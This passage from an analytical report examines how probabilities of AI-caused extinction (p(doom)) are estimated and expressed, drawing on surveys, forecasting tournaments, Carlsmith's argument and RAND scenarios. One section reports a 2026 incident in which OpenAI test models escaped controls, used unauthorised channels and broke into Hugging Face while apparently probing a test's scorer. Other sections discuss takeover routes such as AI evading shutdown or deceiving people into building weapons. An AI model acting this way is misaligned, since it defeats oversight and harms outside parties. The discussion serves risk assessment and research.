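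Conditions matter just as much. Growiec and Prettner distinguish p(doom) from p(doom|TAI), the probability of extinction given that transformative AI (TAI) arrives. They define TAI as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. If nearly all the danger comes from TAI, the two are related by

p(doom) ≈ probability that TAI arrives × p(doom|TAI)

Two economists could both put p(doom|TAI) at 20 percent and still give very different estimates of p(doom) for this century. If one thinks TAI is 90 percent likely to arrive this century, her p(doom) is about 18 percent. If the other thinks its arrival is 10 percent likely, his is about 2 percent. They disagree only about whether TAI will arrive this century, but a reader who saw only their final estimates would probably think they disagreed about how dangerous it would be.

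### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) states the event, deadline and conditions of its estimate unusually clearly. Joseph Carlsmith, who was then working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, broke the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. He considered AI systems that can make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science or military strategy. He estimated the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones were true, then multiplied the six probabilities.

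| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Making them safe is much harder than making unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
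| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5 percent. He raised his estimate to more than 10 percent in May 2022, but the original calculation is still a good example of how much the conditions matter. The same premises that give 5 percent overall also imply that the probability of catastrophe is about 8 percent given only that people can build such systems, and about 25 percent given that they can build them, have strong incentives to do so, and find safe ones much harder to make.

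Carlsmith's catastrophe is the permanent disempowerment of humanity, which might or might not include everyone's death, so it would be wrong to quote him as giving a 5 percent chance of extinction. He counted only catastrophes caused by AI systems seeking power, not those in which people use AI to harm each other. He regarded the product of his six probabilities as a lower bound even for the catastrophes he counted, since one could happen without all six premises being true, and he thought he would add a percentage point or two for this.

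Breaking an estimate into steps makes it easier for others to see where they disagree, but it does not make the inputs more reliable. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, his answer ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. He also worried that using more premises could lower the result, because people are reluctant to call any premise nearly certain, so each extra one lowers the product. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He did not think this check settled much, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

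### Surveys of AI researchers

The most widely quoted group estimates come from AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley. Katja Grace led its surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the organisation's *FAQ* on its methods. In 2022, the median answer was a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if people build high-level machine intelligence. AI Impacts uses this term for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

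*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. One question was how probable it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question gave no deadline and specified no particular kind of AI. AI Impacts asked researchers the same question again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026.

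| Survey | Deadline in the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | none | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2023 | within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| December 2024 | none | 10% | 18.3% |

The 2023 figures for the question with no deadline come from 1,321 answers, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Adding a 100-year deadline lowered the mean by less than two points and left the median unchanged. Researchers may have expected nearly all of the danger to come within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline.

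*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, describes the newest survey. AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses who had published at one of six major AI venues in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 remained in the analysis after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. When it pooled three versions of the extinction question, 51 percent of respondents put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or higher, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or higher.

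The median doubled between the two surveys, which probably exaggerates the change in opinion. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a fairly small shift can move the middle answer from 5 to 10 percent. The mean rose by only about two points. It is higher than the median in every row because a minority gave very high answers. The two are easy to mix up. IFLScience, a science news site, reported the 2023 median of 5 percent as the mean, which was actually more than three times as high.

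These surveys are also poor evidence of what the people closest to the technology think. Their authors believe they under-represent researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less and less in the venues AI Impacts draws on. Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 didn't respond, and it published the answers more than 18 months after collecting them. The answers predate the summer 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke out of tests and attacked outside companies.

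*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The models' typical answer matches the newest human median, but it should not count as independent evidence, because language models learn from text that includes many discussions of p(doom).

### The tournament and later panels

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, asked about extinction alone in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. The participants included superforecasters, who are forecasters selected for an unusually accurate record on short-range questions, and experts on AI and other dangers. The organisers gave them background material, including earlier estimates where these existed, and the experts debated the questions before giving final answers. The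 institute also asked members of the public. These were the median probabilities that AI would cause human extinction by each date:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| General public | 0.001% | 1% | 2% |

The AI experts' median estimate for 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. Moving the deadline from 2030 to 2100 made a much larger difference, multiplying the superforecasters' median by 3,800 and the experts' by 150.

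The tournament's 3 percent and the AI Impacts median of 5 percent from the following year come from different questions. The AI Impacts question included permanent disempowerment and had no deadline. Either difference could account for the gap, so the higher figure doesn't show that AI researchers had become more worried. The tournament is also old for this field. At the time, superforecasters doubted that AI would match general human ability soon, and they might give different answers now.

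The newest estimates from people who work on the problem are much higher. In February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, 59 attendees gave a median estimate of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Most were leaders or prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields. They have studied the question more than most people, but someone who thought the risk negligible would probably not have chosen that career or attended the summit.

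### Percentages, odds and wording

Even when a question specifies an event and a deadline, people's answers can vary widely depending on how they are asked to respond. In an experiment linked to the tournament, members of the public estimated the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100. The median was 5 percent, or 1 in 20, among those who answered in percentages. It was 1 in 30 million among those who answered in odds after seeing examples of very unlikely events.

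This does not mean that the true chance is closer to 1 in 30 million. The organisers asked for odds instead of percentages and also gave examples of very rare events, so the examples may have affected the answers as much as the odds did. The examples might encourage people to give a very small number, while a question about percentages might encourage them to treat 1 percent as the smallest reasonable answer. Many of those who answered 5 percent may have meant only "small, but worth worrying about".

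AI researchers work with probabilities more often than the public does, so the effect on them may be weaker. But the AI Impacts medians are also round percentages, and wording did affect the researchers' answers. In 2023, 38 percent of them gave at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome from high-level machine intelligence. When the question was about extinction or disempowerment, Grace and colleagues found that up to 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance, depending on the version of the question.

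The 2024 survey had an even stranger result. Researchers gave 2042 as the year when there would be an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for an even chance of every occupation being automated. Portfolio notes that the people who ran the survey cannot fully explain the 56-year gap. Anyone who bases an estimate of p(doom) by 2100 on when advanced AI will arrive could get a very different answer depending on which date she uses.

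Estimates can depend on who answers as well as how they answer. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question by choosing from ranges such as 40 to 60 percent. Their mean was 50.5 percent, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023. The organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question, which may have led people to imagine AI development with nobody trying to make it safe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists this as one possible reason for the gap, along with the answer ranges, the two years between the surveys and the fact that people chose to attend.

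### p(doom) on the ICD 203 scale

Most of these figures have a corresponding term in ICD 203. The table uses the first of the directive's two sets.

| Estimate | Figure | ICD 203 term |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median, extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | none (below the scale) |
| AI experts' median in the tournament, extinction by 2100 | 3% | almost no chance |
| AI Impacts median, December 2024 | 10% | very unlikely |
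| AI Impacts mean, December 2024 | 18.3% | very unlikely |
| Summit attendees' median, February 2026 | 25% | unlikely |
| Irving | about 50% | roughly even chance |
| Yampolskiy | 99.9% | none (above the scale) |

"Very unlikely" is a fair description of 10 percent, but officials usually read the phrase in reports on more ordinary events, such as whether a government will lose a vote, where a very unlikely outcome often needs no further attention. A 10 percent chance is about the chance of getting three heads in a row with a fair coin. Few people would accept that risk of human extinction, but a busy reader might overlook it when it is described as "very unlikely". The problem is worse for the tournament experts' 3 percent, which becomes "almost no chance".

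The scale's terms are also too broad to show some changes that matter. Carlsmith's original 5.1 percent and a revised figure of, say, 11 percent both fall within "very unlikely", so a reader who saw only the term would not know that his estimate had more than doubled. This is acceptable for most intelligence questions, where the evidence is as inexact as Kent found it.

The superforecasters' estimates of 0.38 percent for 2100 and 0.0001 percent for 2030 both fall below the scale's lower limit of 1 percent. The first is roughly the chance of flipping eight heads in a row, and the second roughly the chance of flipping twenty. With today's population of 8.3 billion, they amount to about 32 million and 8,300 expected deaths, respectively. At the top of the scale, Yampolskiy's estimate is 99 percent in Field's paper, 99.9 percent in *The AI Risk Spectrum* and 99.99 percent in Axios. These figures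 differ by less than one percentage point, but they put humanity's chance of escaping doom at 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.

A general-purpose scale is therefore a poor fit for extreme outcomes. Adding terms for smaller probabilities would let forecasters express such differences, though it would not help them choose the right number. In the meantime, an analyst can give the number with the term and say what the number refers to: "In December 2024, the median AI researcher surveyed put the chance that AI will ever cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10 percent (very unlikely)."

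## How much confidence AI extinction estimates deserve

The median AI researcher's estimate of 10 percent gives a likelihood but no confidence level. On present evidence, confidence should be low, both in estimates of 10 percent and in most of the much smaller ones. Two of Friedman and Zeckhauser's components of confidence, the reliability of the evidence and the range of reasonable opinion, strongly support a low rating. The case is weaker for another component, responsiveness to new information.

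### The missing reference class

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to supply a base rate for a new one. A hydrologist estimating flood risk might have a hundred years of river records to use. Forecasters estimating extinction risk from AI have no records of other species that built machines more capable than themselves, so they have to pick an analogy, and their choice largely determines their estimate.

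*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the analogies that two groups of forecasters used in 2023. The group worried about AI reasoned from what happens when a more intelligent species arrives. Humans, for example, wiped out large mammals on most continents. The sceptics reasoned from the fact that the world usually changes slowly. Both analogies draw on real cases, but neither fits AI well. People design AI systems, test them and decide when to release them, while the mammals had no such control over humans. And the slow changes of the past happened when only people could invent things.

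Someone could instead count the new technologies that people once feared would kill everyone. None has, but this record is biased because nobody would be alive to count one that did. Even taken at face value, the record only loosely limits the risk. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a short record, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the observed cases. If a hundred such technologies had not caused extinction, the rule would give a 1 in 102 chance, or about 1 percent, that the next one will.

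Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ecology of AI Risk*, use biology more modestly, deriving three indicators of AI risk from models of populations and ecosystems. Such indicators might help governments notice a growing danger, but they don't supply a base rate for extinction.

### Arguments with many steps

Without a base rate, forecasters rely on arguments with several steps, such as Carlsmith's six premises. When asked for the sceptics' best points, one worried participant in the 2023 project wrote that long chains of reasoning about vague concepts like "intelligence" often turn out to be wrong. The sceptics stressed that extinction would require many things to go wrong in a short time, while another worried participant thought humanity's survival depended on many things going right.

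An estimate of extinction risk can depend heavily on which outcome a person treats as the default. Suppose one person treats survival as the default and thinks extinction requires six failures, each 80 percent likely if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of extinction is then 26 percent. Another person treats extinction as the default and thinks survival requires six successes, each also 80 percent likely if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of survival is then 26 percent, and the chance of extinction is 74 percent. The arithmetic is correct both times, and there is little evidence to show which default is right.

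### The attack on Hugging Face

Observed behaviour can make some of the steps more reliable. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls that should have kept them off the internet, communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

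OpenAI traced the behaviour back to May, more than two months before the attack, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports. The company concluded that its alignment had failed as much as its security. (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.)

Harming people does not seem to have been the models' goal. Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for answers that would help them pass a hacking test, though METR, which evaluates AI systems, later judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was fairly cautious. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical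 report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Outsiders depend largely on OpenAI's own account of the weeks before that.

The attack supports the premise that AI systems will seek access and resources that nobody meant them to have. Researchers had predicted this from a theory called instrumental convergence, which holds that systems with very different goals may all try to get more resources because resources help with almost any goal. This supports the first half of the fourth premise in Carlsmith's argument, that some systems will seek power in unintended ways. The second half requires more than $1 trillion in damage, and the attack caused far less.

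The attack provides no evidence for the fifth premise, that such behaviour will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. If Carlsmith raised the probability of his fourth premise from 65 to 100 percent, the product would rise from 5.1 to only 7.9 percent, because the fifth premise would still be at 40 percent. The attack also provides no evidence that an AI with that much power would kill everyone. A system that breaks into a company to do well on a test has shown that it will ignore limits, but it has no obvious reason to want people dead.

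The attack may also be relevant to his third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use. But it was one failure at one company, with safeguards deliberately reduced, so it is weak evidence of how hard the problem will be to fix.

### RAND's extinction scenarios

Researchers don't have to wait for an accident to study whether AI could kill everyone. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer and his colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, tried to disprove their starting hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens, and malicious geoengineering (deliberately changing the climate to do harm), and asked whether each could kill everyone and what an AI would need to use it.

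Nuclear weapons seemed the least capable of causing human extinction. The team judged that even if an AI launched every warhead in the world, some people would probably survive because humans are so numerous and widespread. Pathogens were a more plausible threat. But a disease that killed 99.99 percent of today's 8.3 billion people would leave about 830,000 alive, and to kill everyone, an AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Geoengineering could in principle make the whole Earth uninhabitable if an AI produced huge quantities of very powerful greenhouse gases before anyone stopped it.

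An AI would also need the aim of causing extinction, control over important physical systems, the ability to get help from people while hiding its purpose, and some way to keep running after they were gone. RAND concluded that extinction would be extremely hard to cause but that it could not rule it out. As The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports, the team thought that AI could still do great damage if people gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions. (Despite that headline, RAND analysed scenarios and did not run a wargame.)

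In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer writes that pandemics and nuclear war seem to him more tangible concerns than AI doom. He did not set out to find AI extinction plausible, so his failure to rule it out is somewhat stronger evidence. But "cannot rule out" is compatible with a probability of 5 percent or of one in a million. The study is evidence about how extinction could happen, but it can't be converted into a percentage.

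Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that the obstacles to extinction would disappear once people had lost control. An AI in charge could order one part of the population to kill another, or give a few people a false reason to build weapons, which it would then use on everybody. Past genocides needed little technology. The AI would also not need to hurry, since it might have billions of years.

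This is a good reply to anyone who cites RAND to show that humanity would survive a loss of control. It is less effective against RAND's claim that extinction is hard to cause, because it assumes that the AI has already gained lasting control over everyone, which is one of the hardest steps. The reply also leaves out the deadline, since an AI that kills people off over thousands of years adds nothing to the probability of extinction by 2100.

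Overall, the reliability of the evidence is low. The evidence is strongest for the early steps, in which AI becomes capable and sometimes acts against its makers' intentions. The case for the later steps, in which AI overcomes all human resistance and kills the last survivors, still depends almost entirely on argument.

### The adversarial collaboration

Survey answers might differ widely just because many respondents haven't thought about the question for long. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this explanation in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and to agree on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and his colleagues published a full report in 2024 and a journal version in 2025.

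The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the 2022 tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and general researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the chance above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them.

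Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, debated online and held a video call with an opponent every two weeks. Most of the sceptics also attended question sessions with outside experts on AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million or its yearly output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. This definition is narrower than Carlsmith's because it excludes an AI takeover that leaves billions of people alive and the economy running.

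| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The concerned group's median estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 170 times at the end. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, mostly for reasons other than the sceptics' arguments, and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public reacted to AI that spring, after the release of GPT-4. One of those three went from 60 to 30 percent.

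Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap well either. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments much as the other side had put them. Some participants still complained that their opponents had missed the point, so a deeper misunderstanding remains possible.

The gap between the medians shows that a very wide range of opinion can survive weeks of paid, moderated discussion among people who know the arguments. Confidence should therefore also be low on the second of Friedman and Zeckhauser's components, the range of reasonable opinion. The gap does not measure how divided experts are in general, because the organisers chose these 22 people for their disagreement.

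### What the two sides disagreed about

The groups agreed on more than their estimates suggest. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people at mental work in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. But they disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

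The institute also asked for the probability of a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The concerned group's median was 40 percent and the sceptics' was 30 percent. Much of the dispute over p(doom) by 2100 is therefore about how soon the danger will come.

The difficulty of killing the last survivors matters less than the debate over RAND's study might suggest. Asked whether AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the concerned group gave a median probability of 32 percent and the sceptics gave 1 percent. The sceptics thought this more likely than an existential catastrophe but remained far from the concerned group. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals and how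 well society would respond.

The project mainly aimed to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's estimates. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and the institute asked for forecasts on the most promising ones, nearly all of which had a deadline of 2030. The question that would most narrow the gap between the groups' estimates was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude that leading AI models could devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside a test. It would narrow the gap more than any other question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

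Even this question explained only about 5 percent of the disagreement. The institute's typical case was a pair given the invented names Blake and Yael. Blake put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2 percent, and Yael put it at 22.9 percent.

| METR's finding by 2030 | Blake's estimate | Yael's estimate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| AI does not have them | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

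A positive finding would widen the gap between their estimates, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. But both thought a negative finding was more likely, and that would lower Yael's estimate. On average, they could expect the gap to shrink by about one point.

The attack on Hugging Face only partly supports a positive answer. Breaking into another company's systems is one way to acquire resources, but a positive answer also requires that AI can copy itself and evade shutdown in the outside world.

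### Whether good forecasters agree about the risk

A wide range of opinion would matter less if the most accurate forecasters were all at one end of it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks this for participants in the institute's 2022 tournament. It scores their forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers, on subjects such as AI benchmarks, renewable energy and nuclear weapons.

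Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, but superforecasters underestimated it more. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to what happened, and experts gave 24.6 percent.

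This is only a weak reason to trust the experts' higher estimates of extinction, because experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, and there they were further from the truth. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million.

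The correlations between participants' short-range accuracy scores and their risk estimates for 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. An official therefore can't narrow the range of estimates by listening only to people with the best short-range records.

The scores are a limited test. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change, and that rule will look accurate every year until an extinction happens, because it can never predict one. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts gave it 9 percent.

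### How far the estimates would move

The adversarial collaboration also provides direct evidence on responsiveness. For each crux, participants estimated the chance that it would happen and the chance of existential catastrophe if it did. The institute then calculated what their estimate of catastrophe would be if it didn't. The table shows each group's medians for five of the cruxes. The medians were calculated separately, so the numbers in a row do not combine exactly.

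| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: estimate if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: estimate if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters' median for extinction reaches 5% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
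| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

Some of these updates are large, but participants usually thought the events that would prompt them were unlikely. A sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold if evaluators found the dangerous abilities, though the median sceptic put the chance of that at only 1%. The concerned group's median would hardly change. Some members thought the finding would mean less time to prepare, while others thought it would show that evaluators could catch the danger early.

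Rosenberg and colleagues measured how much each participant expected to learn from a question, as a share of what they would learn from an oracle who told them whether the catastrophe would happen. Even when participants chose their own best questions, the median share was only 5.3 percent for the concerned group and 9.5 percent for the sceptics. A share of 5.3 percent is like starting with a 25 percent estimate of the catastrophe's probability and having a one-in-five chance of lowering it to about 6 percent and a four-in-five chance of raising it to about 30 percent.

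Several popular indicators were nearly useless. Faster US economic growth and a legal requirement to test AI systems before release would not have changed the median participant's estimate in either group. The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds, probably because a trusted colleague who changes her mind has learned something. But a government would need to know what she learned, so these changes of mind are a poor warning sign for policy.

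Participants expected to change their estimates little, so p(doom) does better on responsiveness than on the other two components. This is weak support for the estimates, though, because 2100 is far away and no single event before 2030 would settle much. The institute also didn't ask how participants would respond if several surprising things happened together.

People may also change their estimates more than they expect to. One participant halved his estimate in two months, and Carlsmith more than doubled his within about a year. Moderate would be a generous rating for this component, and even that would not raise the overall rating above low.

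### "10 percent p(doom)" as an intelligence judgment

An analyst who believes that p(doom) is 10 percent has to decide what "doom" means before she can write a proper judgment. Suppose she means human extinction by the end of the century, whatever governments and companies do about AI in the meantime. She could write:

> AI is very unlikely (about 10 percent) to cause human extinction by the end of 2100. This figure takes into account the chance that governments and companies will reduce the danger.
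>
> Confidence in this judgment is low. No past event is similar enough to supply a base rate. Incidents in 2026 support the claim that AI systems sometimes break through human controls, but they do not show that AI could or would kill everyone. Informed forecasters' estimates of extinction or irreversible collapse run from far below 1 percent to 55 percent, and weeks of discussion did little to bring them together. No single event before 2030 is likely to settle the question.
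>
> The estimate would rise if:
> - independent evaluators found that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside a test
> - AI systems killed people in several incidents of growing size
> - AI systems could run power plants and factories for long periods without human help
>
> The estimate would fall if:
> - researchers who now expect alignment to fail accepted a solution that had worked in tests
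> - AI systems became much more capable over several years without another attack like the one on Hugging Face
> - major powers enforced an agreement to limit dangerous AI development

This keeps likelihood and confidence in separate sentences, as ICD 203 requires, and gives the reasons for the low rating. Most of the signs to watch for are events outsiders could observe. Several resemble cruxes from the adversarial collaboration, and the one about power plants and factories comes from RAND's point that an AI would have to survive without people.

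Ideally, the analyst would also explain how she arrived at 10 percent. She might have built it up from premises, as Carlsmith did, or averaged the forecasts of two camps. The simple average of the collaboration's final medians, 0.12 and 20 percent, is almost exactly 10 percent. But converting the two probabilities to odds and taking their geometric mean, another common way to combine forecasts, gives 1.7 percent. A figure that can fall by more than four-fifths with a change of averaging method has a weak basis, even if every forecaster behind it was careful.

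### "Below 1 percent"

Sceptics' estimates need the same treatment. "Below 1 percent" usually lacks an event and a deadline, and it isn't a single likelihood either. It covers both 0.9 percent and one in a billion. The sceptics in the collaboration ended with estimates from 0.0001 to 2 percent, so the highest was 20,000 times the lowest. An analyst who means 0.5 percent should write "0.5 percent", since ICD 203 has no term for anything that small:

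The chance that AI will cause human extinction by the end of 2100 is about 0.5 percent. Confidence in this judgment is low. The estimate rests mainly on two general reasons, that killing every human would be extremely difficult and that the world usually changes slowly. Studies of possible methods support the first reason but have not ruled extinction out. AI has recently advanced faster than most forecasters expected, which weakens the second. The estimate would rise if AI systems proved able to act for long periods outside human control, or if researchers found a practical way for AI to kill isolated populations, and it would fall if progress in AI stalled.

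A sceptic might object that her confidence should be moderate, because her general reasons are much better than a hunch. RAND's work gives some support to her view that killing everyone would be difficult. But she also needs to be confident about timing. If AI displaced humans around 2045, as the concerned group expected, rather than around 2450, she would lose one of her main reasons for a low estimate by 2100. The tournament's scores are a reason for caution about timing, since superforecasters were especially likely to underestimate AI progress.

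If her estimate is 0.5 percent, she can allow at most a 5 percent chance that the right answer is 10 percent or higher. She should raise her estimate if she thinks the concerned group is more likely than that to be right.

### Extinction and lesser catastrophes

Estimates of lesser catastrophes can deserve a different confidence rating because they depend on fewer unsupported steps. Wars and pandemics have killed a million people before, so an analyst estimating the chance that AI contributes to a disaster of that size has past cases to work from, even though AI did not cause them. The attack on Hugging Face is also more relevant here than it is to extinction, because an AI that can break into computer systems might damage hospitals or power supplies without any plan to kill everyone. It wouldn't need to find isolated survivors or keep itself running after people were gone. An estimate for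 a disaster on this scale might deserve moderate confidence, depending on the deadline and the route to harm.

However, confidence does not rise steadily as the catastrophe gets smaller, and it should still be low for estimates of the deaths of more than 60 percent of humanity. The groups' medians for that event differed by a factor of about 30, which is a much smaller gap than for existential catastrophe but too large to count as agreement. Also, no past disaster has killed such a large share of the world's population.

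Permanent disempowerment doesn't require AI to kill anyone, so the argument for it is shorter than the argument for extinction, and some people find it much more likely. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. But the same reader asked whether AI would have displaced humans if people chose to follow AI advisers that really served their interests. Forecasters who answer differently will give different probabilities of disempowerment even if they expect the same future. An analyst who uses "p(doom)" to cover both outcomes should therefore write two judgments, each with its own likelihood, confidence level and reasons.

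## Uncertainty about the probability itself

An analyst who has low confidence in an estimate can express this second-order uncertainty in numbers as well as words. Instead of giving only "10 percent", she lists the probabilities that could be right and says how likely each one is. Philosophers call these probabilities of probabilities "higher-order probabilities".

### Two estimates of 10 percent

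Suppose two analysts, Clara and David, both put p(doom) at 10 percent. Clara has low confidence in her estimate. She thinks there is a one-in-five chance that advanced AI will be very hard to align, in which case the right figure is 42 percent, and a four-in-five chance that it will be fairly easy, in which case the right figure is 2 percent. David has high confidence in his. He thinks the right figure is either 9 or 11 percent and considers them equally likely.

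Clara: (1/5 × 42%) + (4/5 × 2%) = 10%

David: (1/2 × 9%) + (1/2 × 11%) = 10%

Each then sees a test result that is three times as likely under the higher of their two figures as under the lower. By Bayes' rule, this triples their odds on the higher figure. Clara's odds on 42 percent go from 1:4 to 3:4, so she now gives it three chances in seven. David's odds on 11 percent go from 1:1 to 3:1.

| | Clara (low confidence) | David (high confidence) |
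|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 10% | 10% |
| After evidence for the higher figure | 19.1% | 10.5% |
| After equally strong evidence for the lower figure | 5.1% | 9.5% |

Equally strong evidence nearly doubles Clara's estimate but hardly changes David's. The standard deviation, a common measure of spread, is 16 percentage points for her possible figures and one point for his.

With real evidence, people have to judge for themselves whether it is, say, three times as likely under one figure as under another. The concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration disagreed about whether a finding of dangerous abilities should raise estimates of the risk. Two people with Clara's spread could therefore see the same test result and revise their estimates in opposite directions.

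### Whether higher-order probabilities are redundant

A common objection is that the extra probabilities add nothing. If Clara and David each had to make a single bet on extinction, they would accept the same odds, because the weighted average of her 42 and 2 percent is 10 percent. The computer scientist Judea Pearl develops this objection in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (1987). Suppose nature first picks a probability at random and then uses it to decide whether an event happens. Nobody watching the event could distinguish this two-stage lottery from a one-stage lottery with the same average probability. It is also unclear what could make "the probability is 42 percent" true, since once people know whether the event happened, its probability is either 0 or 100 percent.

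The objection is correct for one bet on one event, but it fails when several events depend on the same unknown figure. Suppose a company builds two dams of the same untried type, and an engineer thinks each has a 10 percent chance of failing in its first year. If the failures are otherwise independent, the chance that both dams fail is 3.6 percent if the engineer's uncertainty about that figure is like Clara's, and 1 percent if it is like David's. Humanity can go extinct only once, so nobody can make this comparison for p(doom), and the difference between Clara and David appears only when they learn something.

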